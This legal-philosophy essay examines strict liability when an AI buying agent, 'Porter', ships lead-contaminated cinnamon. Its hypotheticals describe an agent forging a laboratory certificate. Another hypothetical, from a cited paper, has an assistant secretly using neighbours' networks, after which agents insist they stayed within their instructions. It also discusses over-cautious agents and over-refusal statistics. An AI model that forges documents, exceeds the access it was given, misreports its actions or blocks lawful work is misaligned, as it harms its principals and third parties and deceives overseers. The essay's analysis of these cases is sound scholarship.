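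The conclusion changes if Porter has interests that matter morally and the sentence sets them back, because the objection would then apply to Porter as it applies to Keane. Showing that Porter has such interests would require good reason to think that it can feel pleasure or pain, or that things can matter for its sake in some other way. A short shutdown might not set those interests back, even if deletion did. Abbott and Sarch accept in a footnote that "matters would be different" for such an AI. They compare it to an animal, and say that making animals suffer severely to deter others would be unfair, though less unfair than doing it to a human being.

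An AI agent could have interests without being capable of fault. A dog can suffer but cannot be culpable in the way the criminal law requires, so a court that punished a dog would always be punishing the blameless. An agent like that could never deserve punishment. If an agent could also understand and respond to moral reasons, it might sometimes deserve punishment, and a court would have to find out whether it had been at fault. Strict liability would let the court convict it without finding out, which would be as unfair to the agent as it is to a human defendant. All this depends on whether agents have such interests, and Porter's ability to run a spice business does not show that it has them.

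### Abbott and Sarch's case for punishing AI, and against it

Abbott and Sarch mainly consider the second of these possibilities. They set conscious machines aside as science fiction and focus on what they call Hard AI Crime, in which an AI system does something that would be criminal if a human did it, but no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability. In their example, a program that buys class materials for new Harvard students learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and has it shipped to student housing. Students die, although the programmers and the university took reasonable care.

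They accept that nobody should be punished beyond their culpability, but they think this limit protects only beings with interests or well-being. They say AI systems have neither, so a court could punish the shopping program without being unfair to it. They take more seriously the worry that, because the criminal law exists to condemn culpable wrongdoing, convicting something that cannot have a guilty mind might make no sense, even if the conviction wronged nobody.

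Abbott and Sarch first answer that courts already convict corporations, which have no minds of their own. Under *respondeat superior*, a court attributes an employee's state of mind to the company if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and in the company's interest. A court could similarly attribute a developer's intention to an AI system. Abbott and Sarch concede that this is little use for Hard AI Crime, because there may be no human with a guilty state of mind to attribute to the AI, and if there is one, prosecutors can usually charge that person.

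Abbott and Sarch also use corporations to show how an AI system might itself be culpable. Suppose a company learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. Its decisions show too little regard for interests that the law protects, and they think that is enough for legal culpability. A court could say the same of an AI system that is programmed to take account of people's interests and the law but acts as if they hardly mattered. This would at least let a court distinguish a Porter that ignored a warning about lead from a Porter that followed up every warning it had. The second would be blameless under the legal test, and the court could acquit it.

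By analogy with strict liability, a legislature could create offences that only AI systems can commit and that require no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch reply that Duff's complaint about false censure is strongest when the defendant is a person. If they are right, strict liability would be easier to justify against Porter than against Keane. Even strict-liability offences normally require a voluntary act, but a statute could avoid this obstacle by giving AI systems duties to prevent certain harms. A system could then be guilty simply for failing to prevent one.

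Abbott and Sarch say that punishing AI systems would not be unfair to them, because these systems have no interests. But to defend the idea that it would really be punishment, they suggest that AI systems may have interests in Foot's thin sense. These claims are compatible only if thin interests are enough to make something punishment but not enough to make it unjust. That may be so, but Abbott and Sarch do not argue for it, which is a weakness in their argument.

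In "Punishing Artificial Intelligence", Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch ultimately reject punishing AI, though not because it would be unfair to the AI. An AI defendant would need some form of legal personality, and they fear that rights would gradually follow. Convicting AI systems without fault could also weaken the condemnation that convictions express, and expressing condemnation was one of the reasons for convicting them. They would prefer wider civil liability and a designated "Responsible Person", who would have duties to supervise the system and could face criminal penalties for neglecting them. They have "serious reservations" about making that person strictly liable, because they share much of the usual objection to punishing human beings without fault.

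### The wish to punish machines

Many people would still like to see AI systems punished. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 3,315 US residents through Amazon's crowdworking site, Mechanical Turk. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The study randomly varied whether the actor was an AI program, a robot or a human, and whether it was supervised or fully autonomous. Participants then rated how responsible the actor was, how much punishment it should receive and how aware it had been of its actions. They used a four-point scale, which probably ran from 0 to 3, judging by the reported averages.

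| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish the machines less than the humans, but still to a significant degree, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. They doubted that punishment would achieve retribution (an average of −0.89 on a five-point scale with zero as its midpoint) or deter the machine from further offences (−0.75), but were mildly positive about reform (0.55). The main findings held up in a smaller, demographically representative sample of 244 people.

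The comparison with humans is imperfect. Participants who judged a machine were first asked whether punishing one would achieve anything, which may have lowered their later ratings, while those who judged a human went straight to the story. The stories also left out much of the background a court would consider, so the survey cannot show whether people would still want punishment if they knew the machine had taken every reasonable precaution. The survey also predates agents like Porter, and in 2025 Ungless and colleagues still found little research on the question.

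People may not act the way they say they would in a survey. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

People who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish, but when a robot causes the harm, the robot and its makers may both be unsuitable. The philosopher John Danaher has called this problem a "retribution gap". Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, questions whether people's desire to punish makes punishment right. Whether someone deserves a penalty depends on what she did and how far she was at fault, not on other people's anger. The farmer in *Parker v Alder* would have been just as innocent if all his neighbours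 had wanted him punished for the watered milk.

Public anger may still matter. Abbott and Sarch accept that punishing an AI system might comfort its victims, and that people may lose respect for a law that ignores their sense of who is to blame. These are reasons for a legislature to take the wish to punish seriously, perhaps by explaining to victims what went wrong and who will put it right, but they are not evidence that Porter was at fault. Abbott and Sarch cite the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that if it is unjust for a population to demand blood, it is also unjust for the law to satisfy the demand, however prudent that might be.

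## Whether an unjust penalty weakens the rule itself

Suppose the blamelessness objection succeeds, and it would be unjust for a court to fine Keane over the cinnamon. Her AI agent, Porter, still has to place next week's orders under the same statute. People sometimes think they are less obliged to obey an unjust law, but that would be a reason for Porter to take the ban on shipping adulterated food less seriously only if the unjust penalty made the ban itself unjust.

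### Two rules in one statute

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham observed that a statute against theft contains two laws. Anyone can obey "Let no man steal", but only a judge can obey the command to have convicted thieves hanged. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, built a theory of criminal law on this observation. He distinguishes conduct rules, which are for the general public, from decision rules, which are for officials. Penalty rules are decision rules.

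Bentham thought the rule against theft and the instruction to officials to punish it were closely tied, because everyone can learn from an order to hang thieves that they must not steal. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen went further and called the ban on theft superfluous, since the instruction to officials already contains it. Dan-Cohen answers with Hart's point that a fine and a tax both take money, but only a fine is imposed for breaking a rule, and a list of instructions to officials would not show this difference.

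Dan-Cohen also argues that a judge who sentences a thief follows a separate rule about what to do with thieves, not the rule "do not steal". Lawmakers may have good reasons to make that separate rule punish only some of the people who stole.

Dan-Cohen imagines a society divided between two soundproof rooms to show how far conduct rules and decision rules can differ. The public, in one room, hears only the conduct rules, while officials in the other hear only the decision rules. Lawmakers want people to resist threats meant to make them commit crimes, and they worry that a defence of duress would weaken people's resolve. But it seems unfair to punish someone for giving way to pressure that his own judges might not have withstood. In this society, lawmakers can tell the public not to commit the crime, without mentioning threats, and tell the judges to spare anyone who acted under duress.

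In real societies, people may hear about a defence meant for judges and change their behaviour, which Dan-Cohen calls a side effect. He thinks some separation between the public and officials still exists, because ordinary people know much less than officials about how courts decide cases. In an example from the Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), judges could declare that ignorance of the law is no excuse while excusing ignorant defendants in technical language that few outsiders would follow. Dan-Cohen does not recommend such practices, and he thinks they raise moral dilemmas even when they are compatible with the rule of law.

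In *Parker v Alder*, Lord Russell feared that acquitting the farmer would help other sellers evade the food laws. In Dan-Cohen's terms, he was worried about the side effects of a lenient penalty rule.

### Porter and the imagined public

If a strict-liability food statute were split between the two rooms, the public would hear "do not ship adulterated food", and the officials would hear "fine whoever ships it, whether or not they were at fault". Someone who raises the blamelessness objection wants to change what the officials hear, perhaps by adding a due-diligence defence. She doesn't object to what the public hears, and she probably wants people to keep hearing it, since lead is poisonous.

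The blamelessness objection applies to the penalty rule, not to the conduct rule that a law-following agent has to follow. So the objection alone gives the agent no reason to disregard a conduct rule such as "do not ship adulterated food".

Dan-Cohen's main example is the opposite case, in which judges are more lenient than the conduct rule would suggest. As he points out, people are unlikely to complain that a court failed to punish them as they expected. A blameless trader who is convicted does have a complaint, but it is still about what officials do, and they could stop convicting blameless traders without changing what traders may ship.

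Porter resembles the public in the first room, except that it can read the penalty rule along with the rest of the statute and the cases. If Porter is a law-following agent, what it reads about fines does not affect whether it complies. This slightly weakens Lord Russell's argument for convicting the innocent, because a due-diligence defence for Keane would not lead such an agent to check less. The side effect does not disappear, though, since the defence might still lead Keane to choose a cheaper agent or switch off some of its checks.

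Agents need not be like this. In their article on law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues compare the AI henchman, which breaks the law when that serves its principal, to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes said in an 1897 essay that anyone who wants to know only what the law is should look at it as a bad man would, who cares only about the material consequences. On one reading, the bad man treats the law as a set of prices, and a henchman does the same on its principal's behalf.

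Suppose an extra laboratory test costs $150 and would reveal any lead. Without it, there is a 1 percent chance that an inspector finds lead in the consignment and a court fines Keane $10,000. The expected fine is $100, so a henchman skips the test. If the fine were $20,000, the expected fine would be $200 and the henchman would order the test. The calculation is the same whether or not Keane deserves the fine. Strict liability may even make a henchman more careful, because Keane is more likely to pay if the prosecution does not have to prove fault.

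O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the bad man with someone who takes what Hart called the internal point of view. Such a person uses legal rules to guide her own conduct and judge other people's, rather than treating them merely as warnings of what officials might do to her. She need not think the rules are morally legitimate. Whether an AI system can take this point of view is disputed, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers can design one to act as if the law imposes obligations. An agent designed this way would give the ban on adulterated food the same weight whether the fine was $10,000 or $20,000, and whether or not the fine was fair to Keane.

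The case is harder if Porter discovers the lead after the jars have reached the shops and another rule requires sellers to report contamination. Reporting it would expose Keane to a conviction she does not deserve. That injustice counts against obeying the rule, and a loyal human clerk might be tempted to keep quiet. But customers could be eating the cinnamon, which is a much stronger reason to report the lead. The legislature could also remove the conflict by protecting sellers who report promptly.

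### Offences with a star

Many offences require a guilty mind, and it is unclear whether an AI agent can have one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a way round this problem and illustrate it with deceptive business practices, a minor offence in the Model Penal Code that includes making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. A human commits this offence only if he knows the statement is false or is reckless about whether it is. An agent could make the same statement and do the same damage even if it cannot know anything in the legal sense.

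The article suggests that an agent would follow this law if it never made false or misleading statements while trying to obtain someone's property. It also suggests a narrower test, under which an agent commits the offence only if a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the prohibited act to cause the harm. The law could call this "deceptive business practice*", with a star, to avoid confusion with the human crime.

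Dropping the mental element from a human offence would make it a strict liability offence, open to the objection that it punishes blameless people. A starred offence need not raise that objection, because it can set a standard for an agent's conduct without attaching a penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues say that whether agents make harmful false statements should matter more to public policy than whether they are culpable. The objection would apply again if a legislature fined principals whenever their agents committed a starred offence.

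For offences that are already strict, the narrower test holds the agent to a more forgiving standard than its principal. Suppose lawmakers created "shipping adulterated food*", which Porter would commit only if a reasonable person with Porter's information and abilities would have expected the contamination. If nothing pointed to lead, Porter would not have broken the starred rule, but Keane could still be guilty of the ordinary offence. If lawmakers think the starred rule is demanding enough for Porter, they need some further reason to convict Keane when Porter has complied with it.

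### Not knowing that one is breaking the rule

The trader is blameless because she doesn't know about the lead, and her ignorance might also seem to undermine the ban. A conduct rule is supposed to guide people, but if neither Keane nor Porter can tell that a case of cinnamon contains lead, "do not ship adulterated food" doesn't help them decide whether to ship it.

The rule can still guide what they do earlier. Porter can choose suppliers with good records, order tests and hold back a consignment when something looks wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues say that a law-following agent must be able to judge whether an action "runs an undue risk of violating the law", which it can do without being certain. Some contamination may escape every possible check, and the rule then gives no further guidance. Even then, Porter has no reason to disregard the rule, because it has no way to choose between obeying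 and disobeying it.

Ignorance of the law is a different problem, and it may affect agents less than people. O'Keefe and colleagues expect capable agents to find the laws that apply, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. Such an agent would have less reason than Keane to complain about the obscure regulations that worried the White House.

So this argument doesn't give Porter a reason to ignore the ban, but it helps show that an agent with incomplete information follows the ban by keeping the risk of a violation acceptably low.

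### Rules broader than their purpose

Lawmakers sometimes write rules that they don't want people to obey in full. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Greenawalt's observation, in *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law* (1985), that officials adopt some rules because they are easy to draft and administer, without expecting full enforcement. For this reason, a legislature might define a food offence without requiring fault and trust prosecutors to spare careful traders. An AI agent that obeyed every such rule to the letter would ignore the leniency that the drafters had relied on.

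In the workshop proceedings on law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues take this worry seriously. They compare automated compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law, as with traffic rules. They mention research on what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the European Union's data-protection law. Rules that regulators rarely enforce could start to have practical effect, even where legislators never meant them to be applied so aggressively. The proceedings conclude that agents should probably not obey perfectly, at least for many laws. The 2025 article adds that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

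But lawmakers who expected prosecutors to spare careful traders did not necessarily want those traders to ship food with a little lead in it. They may have wanted no adulterated food at all and been lenient only about whom to fine. If so, Porter's full compliance would give them what they wanted.

The worry is stronger if the conduct rule itself covers too much. Suppose the statute bans food with any detectable lead, and a new test can detect harmless traces in almost every jar of cinnamon. Inspectors ignore these traces because they think the legislature was concerned with poisoning. If Porter followed the text literally, it would stop buying cinnamon, and no one would be safer. The sensible response here is to read the ban in light of its purpose.

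Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that this solves the problem. An agent trained to follow the letter of the law may find actions that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. An agent trained to follow the spirit has to work out what the law is for, which requires the kind of value judgment that law-following was supposed to avoid. The difficulty is real, but the agent need not judge by its own values alone. Porter could rely on court decisions, legislative records and published guidance on how much lead is harmful, and could ask Keane to consult a lawyer if these conflicted.

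O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict how a court would rule, which would tie the agents' judgments to a human authority. They already exclude some improper predictions, such as whether the agent could bribe a judge or persuade the president to grant a pardon. For strict-liability offences, the agent should predict how a court would interpret the ban. If it instead predicted whether Keane would actually pay a fine, it would be reasoning like Holmes's bad man.

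Whether lax enforcement is evidence about a rule's scope depends on why enforcement is lax. Ignoring traces of lead because the amounts are harmless suggests a narrower reading of the rule, but ignoring dangerous amounts because there are too few inspectors does not. A henchman would treat the two situations alike, since the chance of a fine is low in both.

This argument is stronger than the one from ignorance, because an agent may sometimes have good reason to follow a rule less literally. But the agent has that reason because the rule covers more conduct than its purpose requires, which could be true even if every penalty under the rule were just. In the cinnamon case, the argument might excuse a harmless trace, but not lead chromate that somebody had mixed in as a pigment.

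### A legislature that convicts the blameless

Another argument is that if a legislature knowingly allows courts to convict innocent people, citizens may wonder why they should defer to its judgment about anything else. Some philosophers tie the duty to obey the law to justice, which might support this view. *The Scope of Our Natural Duties* (Tunick, 1998) discusses Jeremy Waldron's claim that everyone has a natural duty to uphold a just state's institutions, including its laws. This duty is supposed to hold whether or not we have consented to the laws or benefited from them, but it seems to depend on the state being just.

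The best reply is that a state can be reasonably just and still have some unjust laws. If a single unfair penalty cancelled the duty to obey, hardly any state would have had a claim to obedience. Keane's conviction would wrong her, and the legislature should change the penalty rule. But the conviction would not release her from speed limits or building codes, and it would be strange if it released her from the food laws alone.

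Many conduct rules also have support that doesn't depend on the legislature's authority. Lead in cinnamon would harm Keane's customers under any government. The argument has more force against rules that matter mainly because a legislature made them, such as a requirement to file a form by Friday. If courts convicted innocent people on a large scale, perhaps to get rid of the government's opponents, citizens might have little reason to obey such rules.

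O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it is more legitimate for developers to build AI agents to follow democratically enacted laws than to follow values that a company has chosen. That argument would be weaker if the legislature routinely and seriously abused its power. Ordinary strict-liability offences fall far short of such abuse, because their penalties are modest and voters can persuade their representatives to change them.

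### The cost of over-caution

A human trader who fears an undeserved conviction may become too careful. She may reject good suppliers, pay for useless tests or leave the trade. Critics of strict liability cite this as one of its drawbacks. An AI agent that doesn't fear punishment might seem to avoid the problem, since it has no reason to protect itself.

But an agent can be over-cautious without being afraid. If Crateworks, the firm that runs Porter, set it to avoid any chance of shipping adulterated food, Porter's surest way to comply would be to ship nothing. Keane would lose her sales and the shops would go without cinnamon. How often Porter stopped a good consignment would depend partly on how often its tests gave false alarms.

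Developers already face a similar problem with chatbots, which can refuse harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. It correctly refused between 85 and 99 percent of requests that broke the rules but complied with only 71 to 85 percent of those that did not. A model that correctly refuses most prohibited requests can therefore also refuse many acceptable ones. The figures are old and concern OpenAI's content rules, so they do not measure how often a current agent would refuse lawful business orders.

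Mistaken refusals may also affect some groups more than others. The workshop proceedings describe an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women and therefore refuses a man's request that it would accept from a woman. Porter might similarly turn away honest suppliers from a region where other traders had adulterated spices. In warfare, over-caution can lead to deaths. The proceedings give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it.

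A henchman stops testing when another test would cost more than the fines it would probably prevent, so the penalty at least limits its caution. A law-following agent does not use the fine to set that limit, so its designers have to decide how much risk of a violation is acceptable and how much lawful trade they are willing to lose to reduce that risk.

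## Penalties on users, officers and companies

When an agent replaces a clerk, the blamelessness objection shifts to the people behind the agent. They may be slightly worse off than an employer with human staff. If the agent Porter ships bad food, prosecutors can charge only its principals, whereas with a human clerk they could charge the clerk, the employer or both, and a judge who thought the clerk was mainly to blame could go easier on the employer.

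### Two steps from fault

Suppose Keane still employed a clerk. If he ignored a warning about lead and a court convicted him of negligence, the court would be punishing the person at fault. If the court instead convicted Keane for his negligence, she would be one step from fault, because the clerk was careless and she wasn't. A careful clerk convicted of a strict-liability offence would also be one step from fault, since he shipped the food but did nothing wrong.

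Strict and vicarious liability together allow a court to convict Keane because a clerk shipped the food, even though she didn't ship it herself and the clerk was careful. Keane is in much the same position if Porter makes every sensible check and the lead still gets through. A court could convict her although nobody in the business had done anything wrong.

In *Sault Ste. Marie*, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to combine the two rules. The US Supreme Court has been more willing to combine them, at least for food and drugs.

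### *Dotterweich* and *Park*

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them under its own label and shipped them. The Second Circuit described the two bottles that led to his prosecution in *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co* (1942). The label on one listed strychnine sulphate, which the official formula for those pills had dropped nine months earlier. The other contained digitalis tablets with less than half the strength stated on the label. Dotterweich had no personal connection with either shipment, but he ran the business and had told his staff to fill doctors' orders. The jury convicted him on three counts but could not agree about the company. The judge fined him $500 on each count, suspended two of the fines and put him on probation for 60 days.

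The appeals court reversed the conviction. It found nothing in the statute to distinguish senior from junior staff, so if Dotterweich was guilty, the clerk who packed the bottles was guilty too. The US Supreme Court, in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), reinstated the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter admitted that the law might cause hardship, but said Congress had preferred to place it on people who could at least find out about the conditions for selling drugs than on a public that was "wholly helpless". Everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment was guilty, and he left it to prosecutors, judges and juries to decide who that was. Justice Murphy, dissenting, replied that guilt is personal. Dotterweich might have to answer to the company and its shareholders for bad management, but Murphy would not put the stigma of a crime on him unless Congress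 had clearly said so.

The statute did make one exception, for a seller who had received the goods in good faith and could produce a signed guarantee from a supplier in the United States. Keane could have used such an exception if she had obtained a guarantee for the cinnamon.

The second case involved John Park, president of Acme Markets, a much larger business. It was a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Park about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who said that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found contaminated food.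 Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, and the jury convicted him on all five counts. The court fined him $50 a count, or $250 in total.

The US Supreme Court upheld this conviction by six votes to three in *United States v. Park* (1975). It ruled that prosecutors have a case if they show that an officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and failed to do so. If the officer produces some evidence that he was powerless to do either, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

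This defence is narrower than due diligence, because an officer who took all reasonable care may still have had the power to prevent the violation. Keane could have told Porter to have every case of cinnamon tested, so she would struggle to argue that she was powerless, even if no reasonable trader would have paid for so many tests.

*Park* is a weaker precedent for convicting the blameless than it looks, because the FDA had warned Park. The Court allowed the jury to hear about the Philadelphia letter because it showed that he could not simply trust his subordinates to keep the warehouses clean. Justice Stewart, dissenting, agreed with the majority's account of the law, which he considered "the language of negligence". He objected that the trial judge had never explained this to the jury, and had in effect told it to convict Park if it thought he was guilty. The judges in Dotterweich's case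 mentioned no such warning, so his conviction is the clearer example of strict liability.

Warnings can also support much more serious charges. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. The courts disagreed over how much a murderer must know about the risk, but prosecutors did not need strict liability to charge her. A principal who ignores repeated warnings about an AI agent could likewise face a charge of recklessness or negligence. Strict liability matters most for principals whose recklessness or negligence prosecutors cannot prove, some of whom will be blameless.

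### Choosing to use an agent

There are four common reasons for penalising such people anyway. One is that they chose to use an agent, much as Park chose to run a food company. The strength of this reason depends on exactly what the principal chose.

A private user may have chosen very little of what an AI agent does. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder whose AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The householder taps "Yes" and declines to look at the technical details. Three months later, FBI agents call to say that the home network has been using nearby connections, including a defence contractor's. If a legislature made this a strict-liability offence, the householder could be convicted of computer crime for accepting an offer of faster internet. That is a poor reason to convict someone who did not enter a regulated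 trade or take on authority over anyone's safety.

Keane's choice to sell food counts against her, as Park's did against him, but it would count just as much if her clerk still did the buying. Her choice to hand the buying to an agent, Porter, matters only if that was a risky way to run the business. If Porter reads certificates more carefully than the clerk did, the change made her customers safer.

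Crateworks chose to sell the service to food traders and decided which checks Porter would make by default, so it knew what sort of harm a mistake could do. Harrow Labs trained a general model and may never have considered spices. It is fairer to hold Harrow Labs responsible for dangers that any capable agent might pose, such as breaking into computers, than for the details of food law. But all four of these choices were lawful, and as Simons's example of the match in the forest showed, a deliberate choice need not be culpable.

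### Profit

It also seems fair that people who profit from an activity should bear its costs. The householder got a faster connection but no income. If Keane made $600 on the forty cases, she can hardly complain about having to refund the shops and losing that profit. But a $10,000 fine is much more than she gained, and profit alone cannot justify the difference.

Suppose Keane pays Crateworks $100 a month, and Crateworks passes $20 of that to Harrow Labs. Neither firm made more than a few dollars from this consignment, but they may earn such fees from thousands of traders. Without convicting either firm of a crime, the law could reasonably make both contribute to a fund for people their agents harm, as drivers pay for insurance.

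Profit is therefore a good reason to award damages but a poor reason to convict. The farmer in *Parker v Alder* was paid for his milk, as he would have been if nobody had tampered with it, and his profit did not make him guilty.

### The ability to reduce the risk

Frankfurter argued in *Dotterweich* that the seller could protect the public better than the public could protect itself. This is the best of the four reasons, because it partly answers Hart's concern that people should have a fair chance to avoid punishment. But the person best placed to prevent a harm may still be able to do very little.

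The householder could have read the technical details, though few people would have understood them. Keane can choose her suppliers and tell Porter to order more tests, but she can't change how the model evaluates a suspicious certificate. Crateworks can change Porter's checks for every trader at once. It might also notice that another customer has found lead in cinnamon from the same supplier, which Keane could not know. Harrow Labs can train the model to give warnings more weight, though it knows least about any particular consignment.

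Who was best placed to prevent the offence therefore depends on why the lead got through. If Porter skipped a check because Crateworks had switched it off, Crateworks could most easily have prevented the offence. If Keane had told Porter to stop ordering tests because they were expensive, she could most easily have prevented it. A rule that always penalises the user, or always the developer, will often miss the person with the most control. Even that person may not have been at fault, since they may have had no reason to use their control. Whether they were at fault depends partly on what reasonable care requires when an agent does the checking.

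### A modest penalty

The statute Park was convicted under allowed a year in prison for a first offence and three years for a second, as Stewart noted in his dissent. Defenders can point out that Park paid only $250, but that doesn't guarantee the next defendant a small fine.

The same penalty can also affect principals very differently. A $250 fine might be bearable for the householder, but she could lose a job because of a criminal record. Keane might lose customers who read about the lead and assume that she knew. Crateworks could absorb a $10,000 fine, but a conviction might worry other food traders. The same fine would have almost no effect on a large developer, and one large enough to affect it would no longer be modest.

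A modest penalty can still be undeserved, so its modesty helps to justify it only alongside other reasons. It may help to justify a small civil penalty on Crateworks, which chose the food trade, earns money from it and controls the checks. It does much less to justify convicting the householder, to whom the other three reasons hardly apply.

### Agents that act much worse than their principals

These reasons look weaker still if the agent did something its principal would never have done. O'Keefe and colleagues, in the workshop proceedings, thought it unjust to hold the principal fully responsible in that case. Suppose Keane asks Porter for the cheapest cinnamon it can find, and Porter forges a laboratory certificate to get a doubtful batch past a customer's inspection. Under a strict-liability offence, the prosecution has to prove only that Keane shipped adulterated food, so the verdict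 is the same as if Porter had been honest. But her neighbours will hear about the forged certificate and may think she forged it.

The word "fully" matters because Keane should perhaps answer for something. She may have given Porter too much freedom, or ignored earlier signs that it cut corners. Either would be her own fault, and a court could punish her for it without treating the forgery as hers.

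Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent that causes harm to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law should hold Wal-Mart liable if a manager ordered the killing, if company policy encouraged it, or if the company could easily have prevented it by choosing or supervising its staff better. Otherwise the law needs to be able to punish the killer. If an AI agent does the harm, there is no human killer to convict, and the principals may have been careful. They often do not know what goals the agent picked up in training, and they cannot predict every decision it will make. If they checked every decision, the agent would no longer save them any work.

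*How to Count AIs* uses these facts mainly to argue that liability for humans is "harder, more limited, and less effective" than people expect. The same facts also support the complaint that this liability is unfair, because a person who could not have predicted or observed an agent's decision without unreasonable effort or expense had little opportunity to stop it.

Another danger is that the penalty will fall on whoever is easiest to find. In the story of the home network, some agents no longer exist and others insist that they stayed within the householder's parameters, but the FBI can find the householder. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) raises a similar concern about "taskers", people whom AI agents hire through online platforms to do physical jobs. If nobody can identify the user, the tasker may be the only person the police can trace, and the police may be tempted to hold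 him responsible. The law currently protects a tasker who does not know he is helping with a crime.

Krook proposes strict liability for users and taskers where the risk is common knowledge. That restriction helps because someone who runs a well-known risk is usually careless, so the rule, like a speed limit, would convict fairly few blameless people. It would not help much when an agent does something nobody expected, which is the concern in the workshop proceedings.

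Arbel and colleagues would prefer to penalise AI systems directly, through what they call an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and humans own. A court could take the company's assets when its agents did harm. The loss would fall on the human owners, as it does when a court fines an ordinary company.

### Who pays a company's fine

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, sees it as a strength that corporate convictions reach the humans behind the company. Shareholders risk their capital, and officers risk their careers and reputations. But most shareholders in a large company know nothing about its daily business, so convicting the company may punish them for something they did not do.

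Suppose Crateworks has ten million shares and a court fines it $1 million. If the shareholders bear the whole fine, each share loses about ten cents, and someone with 500 shares loses about $50. Crateworks might instead dismiss ten employees or raise its prices. If it raised its prices, Keane would pay part of the fine and might pass her part on to the shops that received the lead.

The shareholders' complaint is fairly weak. They bought the shares knowing the company might lose money, would have shared in its profits, and cannot lose more than they invested. The court does not accuse them of anything, and it does not punish them under Hart's definition, which requires an actual or supposed offender. Their loss is a side effect, like the income a family loses when a parent goes to prison.

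The employees have a better complaint. A receptionist at Crateworks may own no shares, and she can't spread her risk over many employers as an investor can over many companies. She isn't strictly being punished either, but she has still lost her job. A state that fines companies needs a good reason to accept such losses. Bad procedures at the company would be one, but the state needs a different reason if the company proves that it took every reasonable precaution.

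A company may have no interests apart from those of the people in it. If so, convicting a faultless company would be a little like convicting a faultless Porter, since the court would be falsely accusing something that cannot suffer from the accusation. Unlike convicting Porter, though, fining a company always costs somebody money. In a small business, the company hardly shields its owner from that loss. If Keane owned all the shares in her wholesale firm, a fine on the firm would reduce her wealth almost exactly as a personal fine would.

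### Treating an agent's conduct as the company's

Frankfurter wrote in *Dotterweich* that a corporation can act only "through the individuals who act on its behalf." Corporate criminal law still depends on this idea. American courts attribute an employee's acts to the company under *respondeat superior*, and English courts ask whether a senior manager acted within his authority. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager, so its conduct may not count as the company's.

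The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis thinks the idea is out of date. According to Slabe, Diamantis proposes that an AI system's conduct should count as a firm's own if the firm controls the system and benefits from what it does. The law would in effect treat the system as an employee. Where an offence requires a guilty mind, a court could infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct.

This would close a gap, since a company that replaced all its clerks with agents should not become immune from laws that applied to it before. But it isn't obvious who would be responsible for Porter's conduct. Keane gives the orders, Crateworks sets the checks and Harrow Labs shaped the model, and all three benefit. A court might have to convict all of them for one consignment or decide that only one has enough control.

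The proposal also does not address fault when the offence requires none. If Porter's shipment counts as Crateworks's, Crateworks is guilty of a strict-liability offence however good its precautions were. This is Slabe's first reason for wanting a different approach. He also thinks a pattern of conduct may be hard and expensive to prove, and that prosecutors should not have to fit an AI system's actions into the elements of a crime written for human beings.

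### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, would instead create a new offence for companies. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. The system need not have known or intended anything.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it inside the company would count as deployment, as would releasing it to the public.

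The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. It would be liable for its own failure to prevent the harm, not for the agent's act.

Slabe's model is section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The prosecution must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud, intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. He likes this arrangement because the company has the evidence about its own precautions.

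Section 199 applies when someone commits fraud, so somebody has a guilty mind even if the organisation's directors do not. Slabe's offence is triggered by harm, and the company may be the only wrongdoer. Fault can then be found only in the company's precautions, which makes the defence much more important than it is in the British law.

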